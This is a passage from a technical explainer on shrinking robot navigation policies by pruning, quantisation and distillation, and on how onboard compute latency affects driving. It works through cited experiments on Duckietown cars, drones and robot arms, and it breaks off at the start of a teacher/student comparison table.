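The motion model can be wrong too. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry floor may manage only 0.7 m/s² on a wet one, where it needs 0.71 m to stop from 1 m/s. If the tree was proved safe for a braking distance of 0.5 m, the robot would overshoot by 21 cm. Engineers can run the proof for a range of decelerations and sensor errors, which makes the robot more cautious, but they have to take measurements on the physical robot to find out how wide that range needs to be.

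## Pruned and quantised networks

Engineers who keep the neural network instead of replacing it with a decision tree can shrink it to fit the robot's computer by pruning it, quantising it, or both. Neither step changes the robot's observations, so a student that fails afterwards has become worse at computing the right command from them.

### Removing units

Each unit in a network's hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes on the result. *Unstructured pruning* sets individual weights to zero wherever they are in the network, while *structured pruning* removes whole units. According to *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues, 2024), unstructured pruning usually preserves more accuracy for the same number of removed weights. But ordinary processors gain little from scattered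 zeros, while removing units leaves them a smaller network to run.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, used structured pruning on a driving policy with 29 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and two outputs (speed and turning rate). Its number of parameters, counting weights and biases, is

$$(29\cdot256+256)+(256\cdot256+256)+(256\cdot2+2)=73{,}986.$$

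With 64 units in each hidden layer, the same sum gives 6,210, a reduction of 91.6 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from the connections between the two hidden layers. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the other, so cutting both layers to a quarter of their size leaves a sixteenth of these weights.

Irfan and colleagues decided which units to keep by scoring each one on the size of its incoming and outgoing weights plus the size of its bias. This score uses no driving data, so a unit that matters only in the last half metre before a stop line can score lower than one that constantly makes minor steering corrections.

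### Rounding the numbers

Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so quantisation has to spread these values over the range of the weights. Krishnan, Chitlangia and colleagues (2019), in *Quantized Reinforcement Learning (QUARL)*, an early study of quantised policies, did this with equal steps:

$$\delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^{n}},\qquad q=\left\lfloor\frac{w}{\delta}\right\rfloor+z,\qquad \hat w=\delta\,(q-z).$$

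Here $w$ is the original weight, $n$ is the number of bits, $\delta$ is the size of one step, and $q$ is the stored whole number. The offset $z$ ensures that zero is stored exactly, and $\hat w$ is the weight that the network then uses. The brackets mean rounding down. (Many programs round to the nearest step instead, which halves the largest possible error.)

If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, one 8-bit step is $2/256$, or about 0.008. A quantiser that rounds down stores a weight of 0.05 as six steps, or 0.047. If a single outlier widens the range to between −8 and 8, one step becomes $16/256$, or about 0.063, and the same weight is rounded down to zero, which removes its connection just as pruning would.

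Krishnan and colleagues compared policies for three Atari games, trained with the same algorithm and network architecture, and found that those with a wider spread of weights lost more of their score when quantised to 8 bits. The Breakout policy had the widest spread and lost 64 per cent of its score. The BeamRider policy had a narrower spread and lost 22 per cent, and the Pong policy had the narrowest and lost nothing.

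Engineers can limit the damage by giving each small group of weights its own step size, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Xu, Jin and colleagues tested this in *VLAQuantBench* (2026) on large models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. At 3 bits, one model succeeded in at most 20 per cent of simulated attempts when all the weights leading to a unit shared a step size. With a separate step size for every 64 or 128 weights, it succeeded in at least 96 per cent.

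Sixteen-bit floating-point numbers largely avoid the problem because their steps are finer for small values than for large ones. Near 0.05, neighbouring values are about 0.00003 apart, even if the same layer contains a weight of 8.

The values that pass between layers, called *activations*, are harder to quantise than the weights because they change with every observation. *Dynamic* quantisation computes their range at each step. *Static* quantisation fixes the range beforehand using a sample of observations, a procedure called *calibration*. Suppose a unit's output never exceeds 2 in the calibration sample but reaches 5 close to an obstacle. The quantised network then caps the output at 2, so later layers respond as if the obstacle were less urgent.

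A network can be quantised after training, with no further learning. Developers can also have it compute its commands with rounded numbers during training (*quantisation-aware training*), so that its training errors include the effects of rounding. Rounded values change in jumps, which leaves the learning algorithm no useful slope to follow. The algorithm therefore treats rounding as if it left each number unchanged, and adjusts a full-precision copy of the weights.

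### Ten versions of one driving policy

Irfan and colleagues trained their policy with PPO in Gym-Duckietown, a simulator of small robot cars on model roads. Two image-processing networks and a set of filters convert camera images into the policy's 29 inputs, which include the distance to the stop line, the estimated position of a pedestrian, and the previous command. Irfan and colleagues compressed only the network that chooses the commands. This saves little computation, because perception uses most of it, but any change in driving must come from the compressed network.

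The policy had five tasks: following the lane on a small loop, doing the same on a larger loop, avoiding crossing pedestrians, obeying a stop sign, and handling both pedestrians and the stop sign. In the last two tasks, the car had to stop at a line, wait, and drive on. Each of ten versions drove each task from the same eight random seeds, for 400 runs in total. To pass a task, a version had to meet preset limits on measures such as completed runs, collisions and stop violations, and could not do much worse than the original.

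| Version | Units per hidden layer | Precision | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 256 | 32-bit | Reference |
| Quantised only | 256 | 8-bit | All five |
| Pruned | 64 | 32-bit | None |
| Pruned, quantised | 64 | 8-bit | None |
| Pruned, distilled on the combined task | 64 | 32-bit | The two with a stop sign |
| The same, then quantised and retrained at 8 bits | 64 | 8-bit | Apparently the two with a stop sign |
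| Pruned, distilled on all tasks | 64 | 32-bit | All five |
| The same, then quantised | 64 | 8-bit | The three without a stop sign |
| The same, then trained at 8 bits | 64 | 8-bit | The three without a stop sign |
| The same, then converted to 16-bit | 64 | 16-bit | All five |

After pruning alone, the policy failed most of its runs. It completed three of eight runs on each of two tasks without a stop sign and none of eight on the third, and it drove over the stop line in every run of the stop-sign task.

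Irfan and colleagues then used the original network as a teacher to retrain the pruned one. They trained two students with the same loss, learning rate and number of training rounds, but different data. The first trained only on states from the combined task. It completed every run on the two stop-sign tasks and none on the other three, including plain lane following. The second trained on 62,176 states from all five tasks and passed all five. So 6,210 parameters were enough for all five tasks. The pruned network had failed because its remaining weights no longer worked together, not because it had too few.

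Other research suggests that policies tolerate more pruning during training than after it. Ivanov and colleagues trained policies for simulated walking and running figures, using hidden layers of 256 units each. They removed weights gradually during reinforcement learning, then trained further at 8 bits. In most tasks, they could remove 98 per cent of the weights without losing reward. Lu, Alemi and Rawassizadeh (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization and Pruning on Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, pruned finished policies for similar figures. About 40 per cent of these policies could not lose more than 5 per cent of their size without a substantial drop in reward. The timing of the pruning may not explain the whole difference, because Ivanov and colleagues set scattered weights to zero, which does less harm than removing whole units.

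### Stopping and never restarting

The successful student, distilled on all five tasks, was converted to lower precision in three ways. At 16 bits, it still passed every task. After ordinary 8-bit quantisation, it passed the three tasks without a stop sign but completed only three of its eight runs on the stop-sign task, where the 32-bit student had completed all eight. It never drove over the line. In the failed runs, it froze about 20 cm short of the line until time ran out. Irfan and colleagues checked that the network itself, not a software fault, produced the zero-speed commands.

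The student trained at 8 bits failed the same two tasks in the opposite way. It drove over the line in four of eight runs with only the stop sign and in seven of eight with both the stop sign and pedestrians. In the recorded violations it was still commanding 0.077 m/s, so it had slowed down without stopping.

Irfan and colleagues' explanation is that lane keeping tolerates small errors, while at the stop line the right command changes abruptly from driving to waiting and back. A slight shift in where the network switches between them can have a large effect. They stress that their data show where the failures occur, but not what happens inside the network.

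Feedback could turn such a shift into a permanent stop, much as a decision tree can keep returning to the same leaf when nothing moves. Two of the parked car's inputs are its previous commands, which are now zero, and most of the others hardly change. The network will therefore keep commanding zero unless a change in the remaining inputs, mainly the signal that the car has obeyed the stop sign, makes it move. The 32-bit student might respond to that signal just strongly enough to start driving, while the 8-bit version falls slightly short. This is a guess, but engineers could test it by gradually changing the parked car's inputs in both networks and recording when each starts to drive.

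The version distilled only on the combined task complicates the explanation. Irfan and colleagues quantised it, then trained it further at 8 bits on states from the same task. It appears in their list of first failures only for the three tasks without a stop sign, which its 32-bit source had also failed. It apparently passed both stop-sign tasks, so a network with 64 units per layer can stop and restart at 8 bits. It may have passed them because all its training data came from a task with a stop sign, whereas the student trained at 8 bits on all five tasks also had to fit many other situations.

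All these results come from one simulator, one policy and one set of quantisation software, with only eight runs per task. A version that completed all eight could still have a true failure rate of up to about 31 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so "passed" means only that no large fault appeared. The differences between versions that failed nearly every run and versions that failed none are much more reliable.

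### Similar commands, different driving

Ranking the 8-bit versions by how closely their commands matched the original network's put them in the wrong order. Irfan and colleagues report that this ranking would have placed the student that drove over the stop line above the one that froze in front of it, although the first is more dangerous. It would also have led to the rejection of the unpruned 8-bit network, which passed all five tasks.

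The average difference between two networks' commands doesn't show when they differ. If one network commands a speed of zero at the stop line and the other commands 0.077 m/s, but they differ for only 30 steps of a 2,700-step run, their average difference in speed is less than 0.001 m/s. Small, harmless differences in steering throughout the run can produce a larger average difference.

Irfan and colleagues' conclusion that similarity of commands predicted none of their results is too strong. They also measured how well each version's turning commands kept the original's order from smallest to largest. For the 8-bit student that froze, this measure fell below the acceptable level on exactly the two tasks the student failed. Checking similarity separately for each task therefore gave a useful warning, though it could not replace a driving test.

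### Two sets of quantised drone policies

Krishnan and colleagues' navigation results are less favourable than the conclusion their paper is known for, that reinforcement learning policies can use 8-bit numbers without losing performance. They trained three networks in a simulator to fly a drone to a goal, quantised them, and ran them on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer that stood in for the drone's onboard computer.

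| Hidden units per layer | Success at 32 bits | Success at 8 bits | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60% | 45% | 25% |
| 256 | 74% | 60% | 19% |
| 4,096, 512 and 1,024 | 86% | 75% | 13% |

The number of flights behind these percentages is not reported. If there were 100 flights per condition, the largest network's 11-point drop could be due to chance, but all three networks became worse.

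Their general conclusion rests mostly on average scores in games and simulated control tasks, where gains in some tasks can hide large losses in others. For policies trained with one of the four algorithms, the average loss at 8 bits was 8.6 per cent, but that figure combines the 64 per cent loss at Breakout with a 41 per cent gain at Ms. Pac-Man. The gain does not improve the Breakout policy, just as better performance by one robot would not make up for another's failure to turn left.

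Ou and colleagues' palm-sized drone is the strongest counterexample. They quantised its policy after training, calibrated it on observations from closed-loop runs of the navigation task, and checked at three stages that the policy on the drone still matched the one they had trained.

1. They converted the network to a different software format, without rounding, and confirmed that its outputs changed by less than 0.000005.
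2. They flew the 8-bit and 32-bit versions in two simulators, where success rates matched to within the variation expected from chance. In the harder visual setting, a hall with patterned walls and floor markings, the 8-bit version reached its goal in 19 of 30 flights and the 32-bit version in 21.
3. They fed images recorded during real flights to the program on the drone's chip. Its commands had a correlation of 1.00 with the reference commands.

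The third check would detect a faulty conversion or a mixed-up input, but not commands that were all 10 per cent too large, because a constant factor leaves the correlation unchanged.

The second check is the most informative, but it had only 30 flights per version. The true success rate of the 8-bit version in the patterned hall could be anywhere from about 30 percentage points below the original's to 17 points above it. The data are consistent with a loss as large as those in Krishnan and colleagues' drone simulations. Ou and colleagues describe the 8-bit version as consistently slightly worse, but not by enough to explain why both versions did worse in the patterned hall than in a plainer one.

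The 17 real flights described earlier, 14 of which succeeded, used the 8-bit policy. Both failures on the hardest course were crashes in dense clutter, where the policy also tended to fail in simulation. The flights show that an 8-bit policy can navigate, but the 32-bit version did not fly on the real drone, so it is unclear whether quantisation caused any of the three failures.

### What could explain the difference

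Spare capacity is one plausible reason the nano-drone lost little performance. Its network has 1.12 million parameters, 180 times as many as the pruned Duckietown network. In a large network, many units usually contribute to each command, and rounding errors in different directions partly cancel out. Pruning removes some of this redundancy. This explanation fits the Duckietown results, where the same quantisation procedure did no visible harm to the network with 256 units per layer. It also fits the results for the three simulated drone policies, where larger networks lost a smaller share of their successes.

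Size alone does not protect a network, however. The largest of those three policies had more than 2.6 million weights, over twice as many as the nano-drone's network, and still lost 11 points. Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example, a robot-arm model with over 7 billion parameters. It worked as well as before with 8-bit weights, but when its activations also had 8 bits, its success rates on four groups of simulated tasks fell from 92.5–100 per cent to 2.5–64 per cent. Almost all the damage came from the last layer, which has only 28,672 weights and produces the robot's movements directly. When Xu and colleagues kept that layer at full precision, the success rate returned to at least 93.5 per cent on every group.

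Errors in a final layer go straight into the robot's command, with no later layer to reduce them. But another model tolerated an even more coarsely quantised final layer, so engineers have to test each network to find its sensitive parts.

The first layer can also be sensitive to low precision. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, varied the precision of different parts of a network separately, and where low precision reduced the reward, the inputs were generally the cause. Coarse inputs make similar situations look identical, much as missing sensors do. In the Duckietown policy, metres, radians and probabilities probably shared one step size, because the software used a single scale for all the activations in a layer. If the inputs ranged from −8 to 8 and were rounded down, the network could not distinguish a speed of 0.05 m/s from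 zero. But the unpruned network passed every task with the same inputs and procedure, so input rounding can be at most part of the explanation.

#### Calibration data

Ou and colleagues calibrated on observations from the task itself, in closed loop. A calibration sample without enough unusual moments could give the wrong range for exactly those moments. Lu and colleagues suspect this kind of mismatch in their own experiments, where static quantisation did worst overall. One policy for a running figure scored 10,460 at full precision, 3,104 with dynamic quantisation and 1,805 with static. (Some of their original policies had barely learned their task, so comparisons of averages across all of them mean little.)

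Calibration can also make a policy worse. Xu and colleagues applied the same calibration method, using two recorded episodes, to several robot-arm models at 4 bits. With suitable settings, it raised one model's success rate from 0 to 91.5 per cent, but it lowered another's from 61 to about 10 per cent.

*Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) takes its data from the states that the quantised policy reaches when it acts, the same idea as DAgger. On a real robot arm, a policy with 2-bit weights adjusted this way succeeded in 58 of 75 attempts, compared with 59 for the full-precision version. This suggests that the choice of states can matter more than the number of bits, though the arm's model is far larger than most navigation networks.

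Irfan and colleagues calibrated the quantisation ranges on states from development runs. If few of these states showed the car about to leave the stop line, the ranges may have fitted that moment poorly. The unpruned network's results again limit how much this can explain, unless the pruned network's activations varied more.

#### What the network learned from

The 8-bit Duckietown students learned to reproduce a teacher's commands. Kresse and Lampert instead used reinforcement learning at reduced precision from the start, so their policies could learn whatever movements still earned a high reward despite the rounding. On five simulated walking and running tasks, these policies matched full-precision ones with only 2 or 3 bits for weights and internal activations. For a simulated humanoid, 16 units per hidden layer were enough. That network has roughly 6,600 parameters, about as many as the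 pruned Duckietown network.

A small, low-precision network can therefore control a complicated body. But Kresse and Lampert counted a policy as matching if its average reward was within one standard deviation of the full-precision average, so a policy that occasionally fell could still count as a match. Their tasks also had no equivalent of a stop line.

#### The task

The nano-drone's task was probably more tolerant of errors than the stop-sign tasks. The drone flew towards its goal and steered around obstacles, but never had to wait for permission and then start again. It could correct a slightly wrong turning rate 13 times a second. It also limits how quickly its speed can change, which smooths out small jumps between successive commands.

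In *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025), a four-legged robot kept walking over uneven ground with an 8-bit policy on a microcontroller. The paper attributes this to frequent updates and domain randomisation during training. It reports only that the robot did not become seriously unstable, and gives no success rate or comparison with a full-precision policy.

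On the available evidence, the Duckietown failure required both the small network and 8-bit quantisation, since it did not occur in the large network at 8 bits or in the small network at 32 or 16 bits. The experiment does not show that the small network's size was responsible, because the two networks also differed in training. The large one had learned from reward, while the small one was a student that had learned by imitation. If students respond less decisively than their teachers at the stop line, rounding could affect them more, whatever their size.

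Testing two more versions would help to separate these explanations. The first is a student with 256 units per layer, distilled on all five tasks and then quantised. The second is a network with 64 units per layer, trained directly from reward and then quantised. If only the student froze at the line, distillation would be the cause, whereas if only the smaller network froze, the cause would be a lack of spare capacity.

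## Slow onboard computers and late commands

A student can reproduce its teacher's commands exactly and still drive differently on a slower computer, because the commands arrive later. This effect can be missed in simulation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators advance time only after the policy returns an action, whereas a physical robot keeps moving while its computer works. By the time a command reaches the wheels, the robot has left the position for which the policy chose it.

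### Where the time goes

The delay starts in the camera, which takes time to collect light (exposure) and send the image. Perception software may then estimate depth or the robot's position before the policy network computes a command (inference). The command then goes to the motor controller, sometimes over a wireless network, and the motors take time to reach the new speed.

Inference can be a small part of the total delay. On a robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), images took about 30 ms to reach the computer, processing took 5 ms, and inference on a powerful desktop graphics card took 5 ms. A network twice as fast would have saved only 2.5 of the 40 ms. But when the researchers artificially raised inference time to 60 ms, the arm moved jerkily and did substantially worse.

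The *control rate* is the number of commands a robot issues per second, regardless of how old the information behind them is. A robot that processes several images at overlapping times can issue 20 commands a second, each based on an image 200 ms old. A robot can also maintain its control rate by repeating commands. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes automated driving agents that run their model on every second simulation step and replay the previous command in between, so half of their commands do not use the newest observation.

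A low control rate is itself a handicap because the robot has to follow each command for longer. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) trained controllers at 31.25 and at about 7.8 decisions a second. The paper's own method kept most of its performance at the lower rate, while the others lost considerably more. But a higher rate means more decisions per run, which makes it harder to determine which of them earned the reward during reinforcement learning.

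In *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), a navigation model took 196 ms on average on a remote server, including network time, and 204 ms on the robot's own Jetson Thor. The server was slightly faster on average but had *jitter* (variation in latency), with occasional spikes, so the report describes the onboard computer as more reliable for tasks such as following a person.

### Distance travelled before the robot reacts

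A robot moving at speed $v$ covers $vd$ metres during a delay of $d$ seconds.

| Speed | Delay of 50 ms | Delay of 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s (warehouse robot) | 2.5 cm | 5 cm |
| 10 m/s (fast drone or car) | 50 cm | 1 m |

The braking distance adds to the distance travelled during the delay. In the earlier example, braking from 0.5 m/s took 12.5 cm, so a delay of 100 ms raises the total to 17.5 cm. If a person steps out just after the camera has taken an image, the robot also has to wait for the next one. At ten images a second, this can add up to another 5 cm.

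A developer who knows the delay $d$ can add $vd$ to the safety distance, where $v$ is the robot's speed. If the delay varies, the developer has to use the longest plausible delay instead of the average. A one-second spike in network delay adds 50 cm at 0.5 m/s and 10 m at 10 m/s.

### How late corrections cause oscillation

Delay also affects steering. Suppose a robot's heading is off by an angle $\theta$ and it turns back at a rate proportional to the error, with a gain of $k$ per second. If each correction takes effect $d$ seconds late, the heading error changes at the rate

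$$\dot\theta(t)=-k\,\theta(t-d).$$

The robot keeps turning briefly after it reaches the right heading because it is still responding to the old error. Whether this matters depends on $k$ times $d$, which has two thresholds.

1. If the robot returns smoothly, its error shrinks like $e^{-st}$ for some rate $s$. Substituting this into the equation gives $s\,e^{-sd}=k$. The left side is never larger than $1/(ed)$, so a smooth return requires $kd\le 1/e\approx0.37$. Above that, the robot oscillates.
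2. At the limit of stability, the error swings like $\cos\omega t$ without growing or shrinking. Substitution gives $\omega\sin\omega t=k\cos(\omega t-\omega d)$, which first holds when $\omega=k$ and $\omega d=\pi/2$. The limit is therefore $kd=\pi/2\approx1.57$, where each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late. Beyond it, the swings grow.

With a gain of 4 per second, three delays give three different results.

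| Delay | $kd$ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.2 | Returns smoothly |
| 150 ms | 0.6 | Overshoots by about 12 per cent, then settles |
| 400 ms | 1.6 | Swings from side to side, about 5 per cent wider each cycle |

At 400 ms, the swings take about 20 seconds to double, so a short trial could miss the instability. The warehouse robot's turning-rate limit of one radian per second would eventually stop the swings from growing, and the robot would then weave about 15 degrees to either side.

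The control rate also affects the delay. A robot that holds each command for 100 ms acts on information that is, on average, 50 ms older than it would be from latency alone. With a latency of 50 ms and ten commands a second, the average delay is 100 ms, so $kd$ is nearer 0.4 than 0.2, which is just above the first threshold.

A neural network has no fixed $k$, but the rate at which its turning command changes with heading error plays the same role. Training without delay does not teach the network to keep this rate low. With a 400 ms delay, $k$ must stay below about 0.92 to avoid oscillation, which makes corrections much slower. Smoothing the commands with a filter, as suggested earlier for chattering decision trees, adds more delay. When a distilled policy oscillates on hardware, like the camera-guided robot in the next section, latency is one possible cause to check.

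People adjust to delay by themselves. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), volunteers steering a mobile robot remotely drove more slowly as the delay grew. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. A policy with fixed weights slows down only if it was trained to and can detect the delay from its inputs.

### One drone policy on two computers

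In *Air Learning*, Krishnan, Boroujerdian and colleagues (2019) tested how much the computer alone can change a policy's behaviour. (This project is separate from Krishnan and colleagues' study of quantised policies.) They connected a real computer to a simulated drone, which is called *hardware-in-the-loop* testing. The simulator sent the computer a depth image and the drone's velocity and goal, and the computer ran the policy and returned one of 25 actions. They ran the policy on a desktop with an Intel Core i9 processor and a graphics card, and on a Raspberry Pi 4. They kept the time for fetching data and the duration of each action the same on both, so the computers differed mainly in inference time.

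They trained a policy for each of three versions of a 50-by-50-metre arena and ran it unchanged on both computers.

| Obstacles | Computer | Inference | Success | Distance flown | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Desktop | 11 ms | 91% | 27.59 m | 25.3 s |
| None | Raspberry Pi | 396 ms | 80% | 33.06 m | 37.4 s |
| Fixed | Desktop | 10 ms | 84% | 28.70 m | 30.3 s |
| Fixed | Raspberry Pi | 542 ms | 71% | 32.57 m | 34.4 s |
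| Fixed and moving | Desktop | 9.3 ms | 61% | 23.51 m | 21.5 s |
| Fixed and moving | Raspberry Pi | 949 ms | 55% | 32.86 m | 35.4 s |

The arena without obstacles still had walls that the drone could hit. On the desktop, the drone turned towards its goal and flew there directly, while on the Raspberry Pi it set off towards the goal but drifted and took a longer path. If each success rate comes from 100 flights, as in the paper's other tests, the 6-point fall with moving obstacles could easily be due to chance, but the falls of 11 and 13 points probably are not.

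A second test made latency a more convincing explanation. Krishnan and colleagues kept the policy for fixed obstacles on the desktop and added pauses to the program. As inference time rose from 11 to 150 to 300 ms, the average flight grew from 25.64 to 28.27 to 31.11 m and from 24.1 to 32.4 to 47.6 seconds. The pauses also reduced the number of decisions per second, so the longer flights could have come from outdated information, a low control rate, or both.

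The size of the effect may differ on a real drone. The simulator ran at twice real speed, so if the latencies are in real time, the 396 ms latency on the Raspberry Pi was about 0.8 seconds of simulated flight. The policies were also very large for such a computer, with 40 million parameters in two of the arenas and 162 million in the third.

#### Training with the delay included

Krishnan and colleagues then measured how long the Raspberry Pi took for each decision and, during training, added delays drawn from those measurements. They also limited the drone's speed to one they calculated was safe at that latency. On the Raspberry Pi, a policy trained this way succeeded in 83 per cent of flights, compared with 73 per cent for one trained without delay, and its flights averaged 29.0 m rather than 34.2 m.

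The paper reports that the gap in flight time shrank from 38 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but this compares the Raspberry Pi with a desktop slowed by the same delay. The drone's performance in training was now a good predictor of how it would fly on the slow computer. Flights on the Raspberry Pi still took 35 per cent longer than with a desktop at full speed. The lower speed limit and the training delays were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown.

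*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that this kind of training can teach a policy to extrapolate from old observations but cannot make them newer, because their age depends on the network's design and the computer. If the state drifts at a constant, known rate, extrapolation removes the error completely. A robot driving at a steady 0.5 m/s can learn that it is now 20 cm further on than it was in an image from 400 ms ago, but it cannot tell from that image that someone has since stepped out from behind a shelf.

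### Simulating a robot that keeps moving

Some navigation policies avoid the problem of late commands by stopping the robot before each decision, which is slow. *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained for a wheeled robot that keeps moving while it computes. The paper's simulator has two loops.

1. Three times a second, the simulator produces an observation and the policy starts to compute an action from it. The action takes effect at the start of the next interval, 333 ms later.
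2. In the meantime, the simulated robot carries on with its previous command. A faster loop updates its motion 30 times a second, or ten times per decision.

At its top speed of 1 m/s, the robot can travel 33 cm in the 330 ms between an observation and the action based on it, so the policy has to learn to anticipate where the robot will be. Processing the images and running the network took only about 70 ms of that time on the real robot's Jetson AGX Orin. The robot waits until a fixed moment to act, which makes the delay longer than necessary but keeps it constant.

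The faster loop also models the fact that a robot does not reach a commanded speed at once. In continuous form, the change in its forward speed $v$ follows

$$\ddot v=f^2(v^*-v)-2\zeta f\,\dot v,$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded speed, $f$ sets how quickly the robot responds, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the response is damped. Turning follows the same rule. Bono and colleagues fitted these values to recordings of the real robot, separately for speeding up and slowing down.

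They compared this policy with one that used the same speed commands but was trained in a simulator where speeds changed instantly. A third policy chose small fixed movements, such as 25 cm forward or a 10-degree turn.

| Policy | Success in its own training simulator | Success with realistic motion | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed movements | 92.7% | 58.2% | 15% |
| Speeds, instant response | 98.0% | 0.8% | 20% |
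| Speeds, realistic motion | 97.4% | 97.4% | 40% |

The simulated figures come from 2,500 runs in scanned buildings and the real ones from 20 runs in an office. The simulated figures in the first column barely predict the real ones in the second. A policy that seemed nearly perfect in its own simulator became disoriented and kept crashing once the robot had inertia.

The hardware result is less certain because success rates of 40 and 20 per cent mean only 8 and 4 successes out of 20. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of latency, because the motion model also covers inertia and the motor controller's behaviour. Even the best policy, which succeeded every time in a simulation of the office, did much worse in the real one, so other differences between the two remained.

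After further training on a scan of the building, the policy reached a 55 per cent success rate, compared with 80 per cent for a conventional planner that had a map in advance. The planner collided much more often with furniture that its single-plane laser could not detect, but the success rate did not take collisions into account. Bono and colleagues trained their policies by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, so these failures did not come from distillation.

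### Delay in recent navigation systems

Long delays have become more common with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and written instructions into movements. *TIC-VLA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with about a billion parameters to interpret the scene and a faster action policy to steer from the current image. The action policy also receives the language model's latest results, their age, and how far the robot has moved since. During training, Huang and colleagues delayed these results by up to 10 seconds.

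A real four-legged robot ran the system 20 times with each of three computers. It succeeded 17 times with a laptop graphics card (86 ms per action, 3.4 seconds for the language model), 15 times with a Jetson Orin NX (120 ms and 4.8 seconds), and 16 times with a remote workstation (33 ms and 1.7 seconds). The differences in success are well within chance. The workstation's speed may not have helped because communicating with the robot added a delay, which the inference times leave out.

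In simulation, the full system succeeded in 55 per cent of 85 tasks, while a version that stopped steering until the language model had finished succeeded in 33 per cent. Training the policy with delays and giving it the age of its information also raised the success rate, from 31 to 47 per cent, when the system was tested without the final stage of reinforcement learning.

Waiting is less harmful for a robot that stands in one place. *Homeward* (2026) tested simulated arms with a delay of 0.25 seconds per decision. When the arm held still during the delay and used the paper's method for correcting camera images, success rates changed by −3.7 to +1.2 percentage points on two groups of tasks. When the arm kept moving and used observations 0.25 seconds old, unmodified policies lost 15 to 48 points, partly because they repeated movements that the arm had already made. A wheeled robot can also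 stop and wait, but this takes time, and people can still walk into it. A drone has to be steered even while it hovers.

*AsyncShield* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mobile robot that receives waypoints, or short-term target positions, from a model on a remote server about three times a second. It compared a steady 200 ms delay with an irregular connection in which a tenth of the messages took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, 15 per cent never arrived, and the connection sometimes failed for a second or two.

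| Method | Success with steady delay | Success with irregular delay |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the waypoints as they arrive | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Join successive paths smoothly | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Correct the path with a small, fast network | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| AsyncShield | 80.0% | 76.7% |

AsyncShield records the robot's past positions and uses them to recalculate each old waypoint relative to its current position. If a waypoint was 1 m ahead when the server received the image and the robot has since driven 20 cm towards it, the robot now aims for a point 80 cm ahead. Without this correction, it would aim 20 cm too far.

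This conversion does not account for the whole improvement, because AsyncShield also has a local policy that reads a laser scanner and steers around obstacles. Yang and colleagues did not test the methods without delay, so we cannot tell from the 20 per cent how much damage the steady delay did. The fall from the first column to the second is clearer evidence of the effect of irregular connections, though the average delay rose along with the jitter.

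### When a smaller student can drive better

All this gives a small student a possible advantage over a larger policy. Suppose a large network takes 400 ms on the robot's computer and a distilled one takes 50 ms. With a steering gain of 4, the large network makes the robot weave ever more widely. Even if the student's gain is 10 per cent too high, its $kd$ is only 0.22 and the robot returns smoothly. A comparison of their commands on recorded data would favour the large network, because recordings do not penalise delay. (Quantising the large network to 8 bits may also speed it up, with the risks described earlier.)

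In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) ran a network of only 12 kB about 730 times a second on a racing drone's microcontroller. The network needed no camera images because it controlled only the drone's rotation, while a human pilot chose where to fly. The simulator's predictions stayed close to the real drone's motion over the roughly 3 ms that mattered for each decision, but drifted far from it over half a second. Acting quickly can therefore also make a policy less dependent on an accurate simulator.

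A faster network shortens only the part of the delay caused by inference. If inference takes 5 ms of a 40 ms delay, halving it shortens a warehouse robot's reaction distance by just over a millimetre, which would not justify any loss of fidelity near a shelf. Faster inference also does not help a student that misses a pedestrian in every image.

The results of Huang and colleagues give mixed evidence that speed helps. On the same workstation, their system succeeded in 80 per cent of real runs, compared with 50 and 35 per cent for two models with 7 billion parameters, which took about 0.3 and 4.1 seconds respectively to produce an action. This fits the idea that a smaller, faster system can do better, but the three also differ in design and training, and none is a distilled copy of another. When Huang and colleagues sped up their own language model by skipping its written reasoning, it updated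 four times a second instead of once every two seconds. Success in simulation nevertheless fell from 55 to 40 per cent, so the reasoning helped more than newer information did. The fast action policy kept steering in both versions, which probably made the delay from reasoning tolerable.

None of these experiments compares a student with its own teacher on the same computer. Developers could run both in real time on the robot's computer, with the same sensor inputs, and then run the student again with enough added delay to match the teacher's speed. If the student does better than the teacher only without the added delay, speed explains its advantage. If it still does better with the delay, something else explains the advantage, perhaps gentler steering.

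*Modeling and Validation of Quality of Control for Edge-Offloaded Collaborative Navigation* (2026) describes a method that could add the delay on a physical robot. A buffer holds each command for a set time before passing it to the wheels. It uses timestamps from the robot's own clock, so the robot and a remote computer do not need synchronised clocks. The paper used the method with conventional navigation software, but the buffer works the same way whatever produced the command.

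## Distilled policies tested on real robots

When a distilled policy does worse on a real robot than its teacher did in simulation, the drop in performance can come from distillation, the reality gap or both. To separate these causes, engineers need success rates for both the teacher and the student, each in simulation and on the robot.

### The four-way comparison

Suppose the four rates are as follows.

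| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | 85% |
| Student | 93% | 63% |

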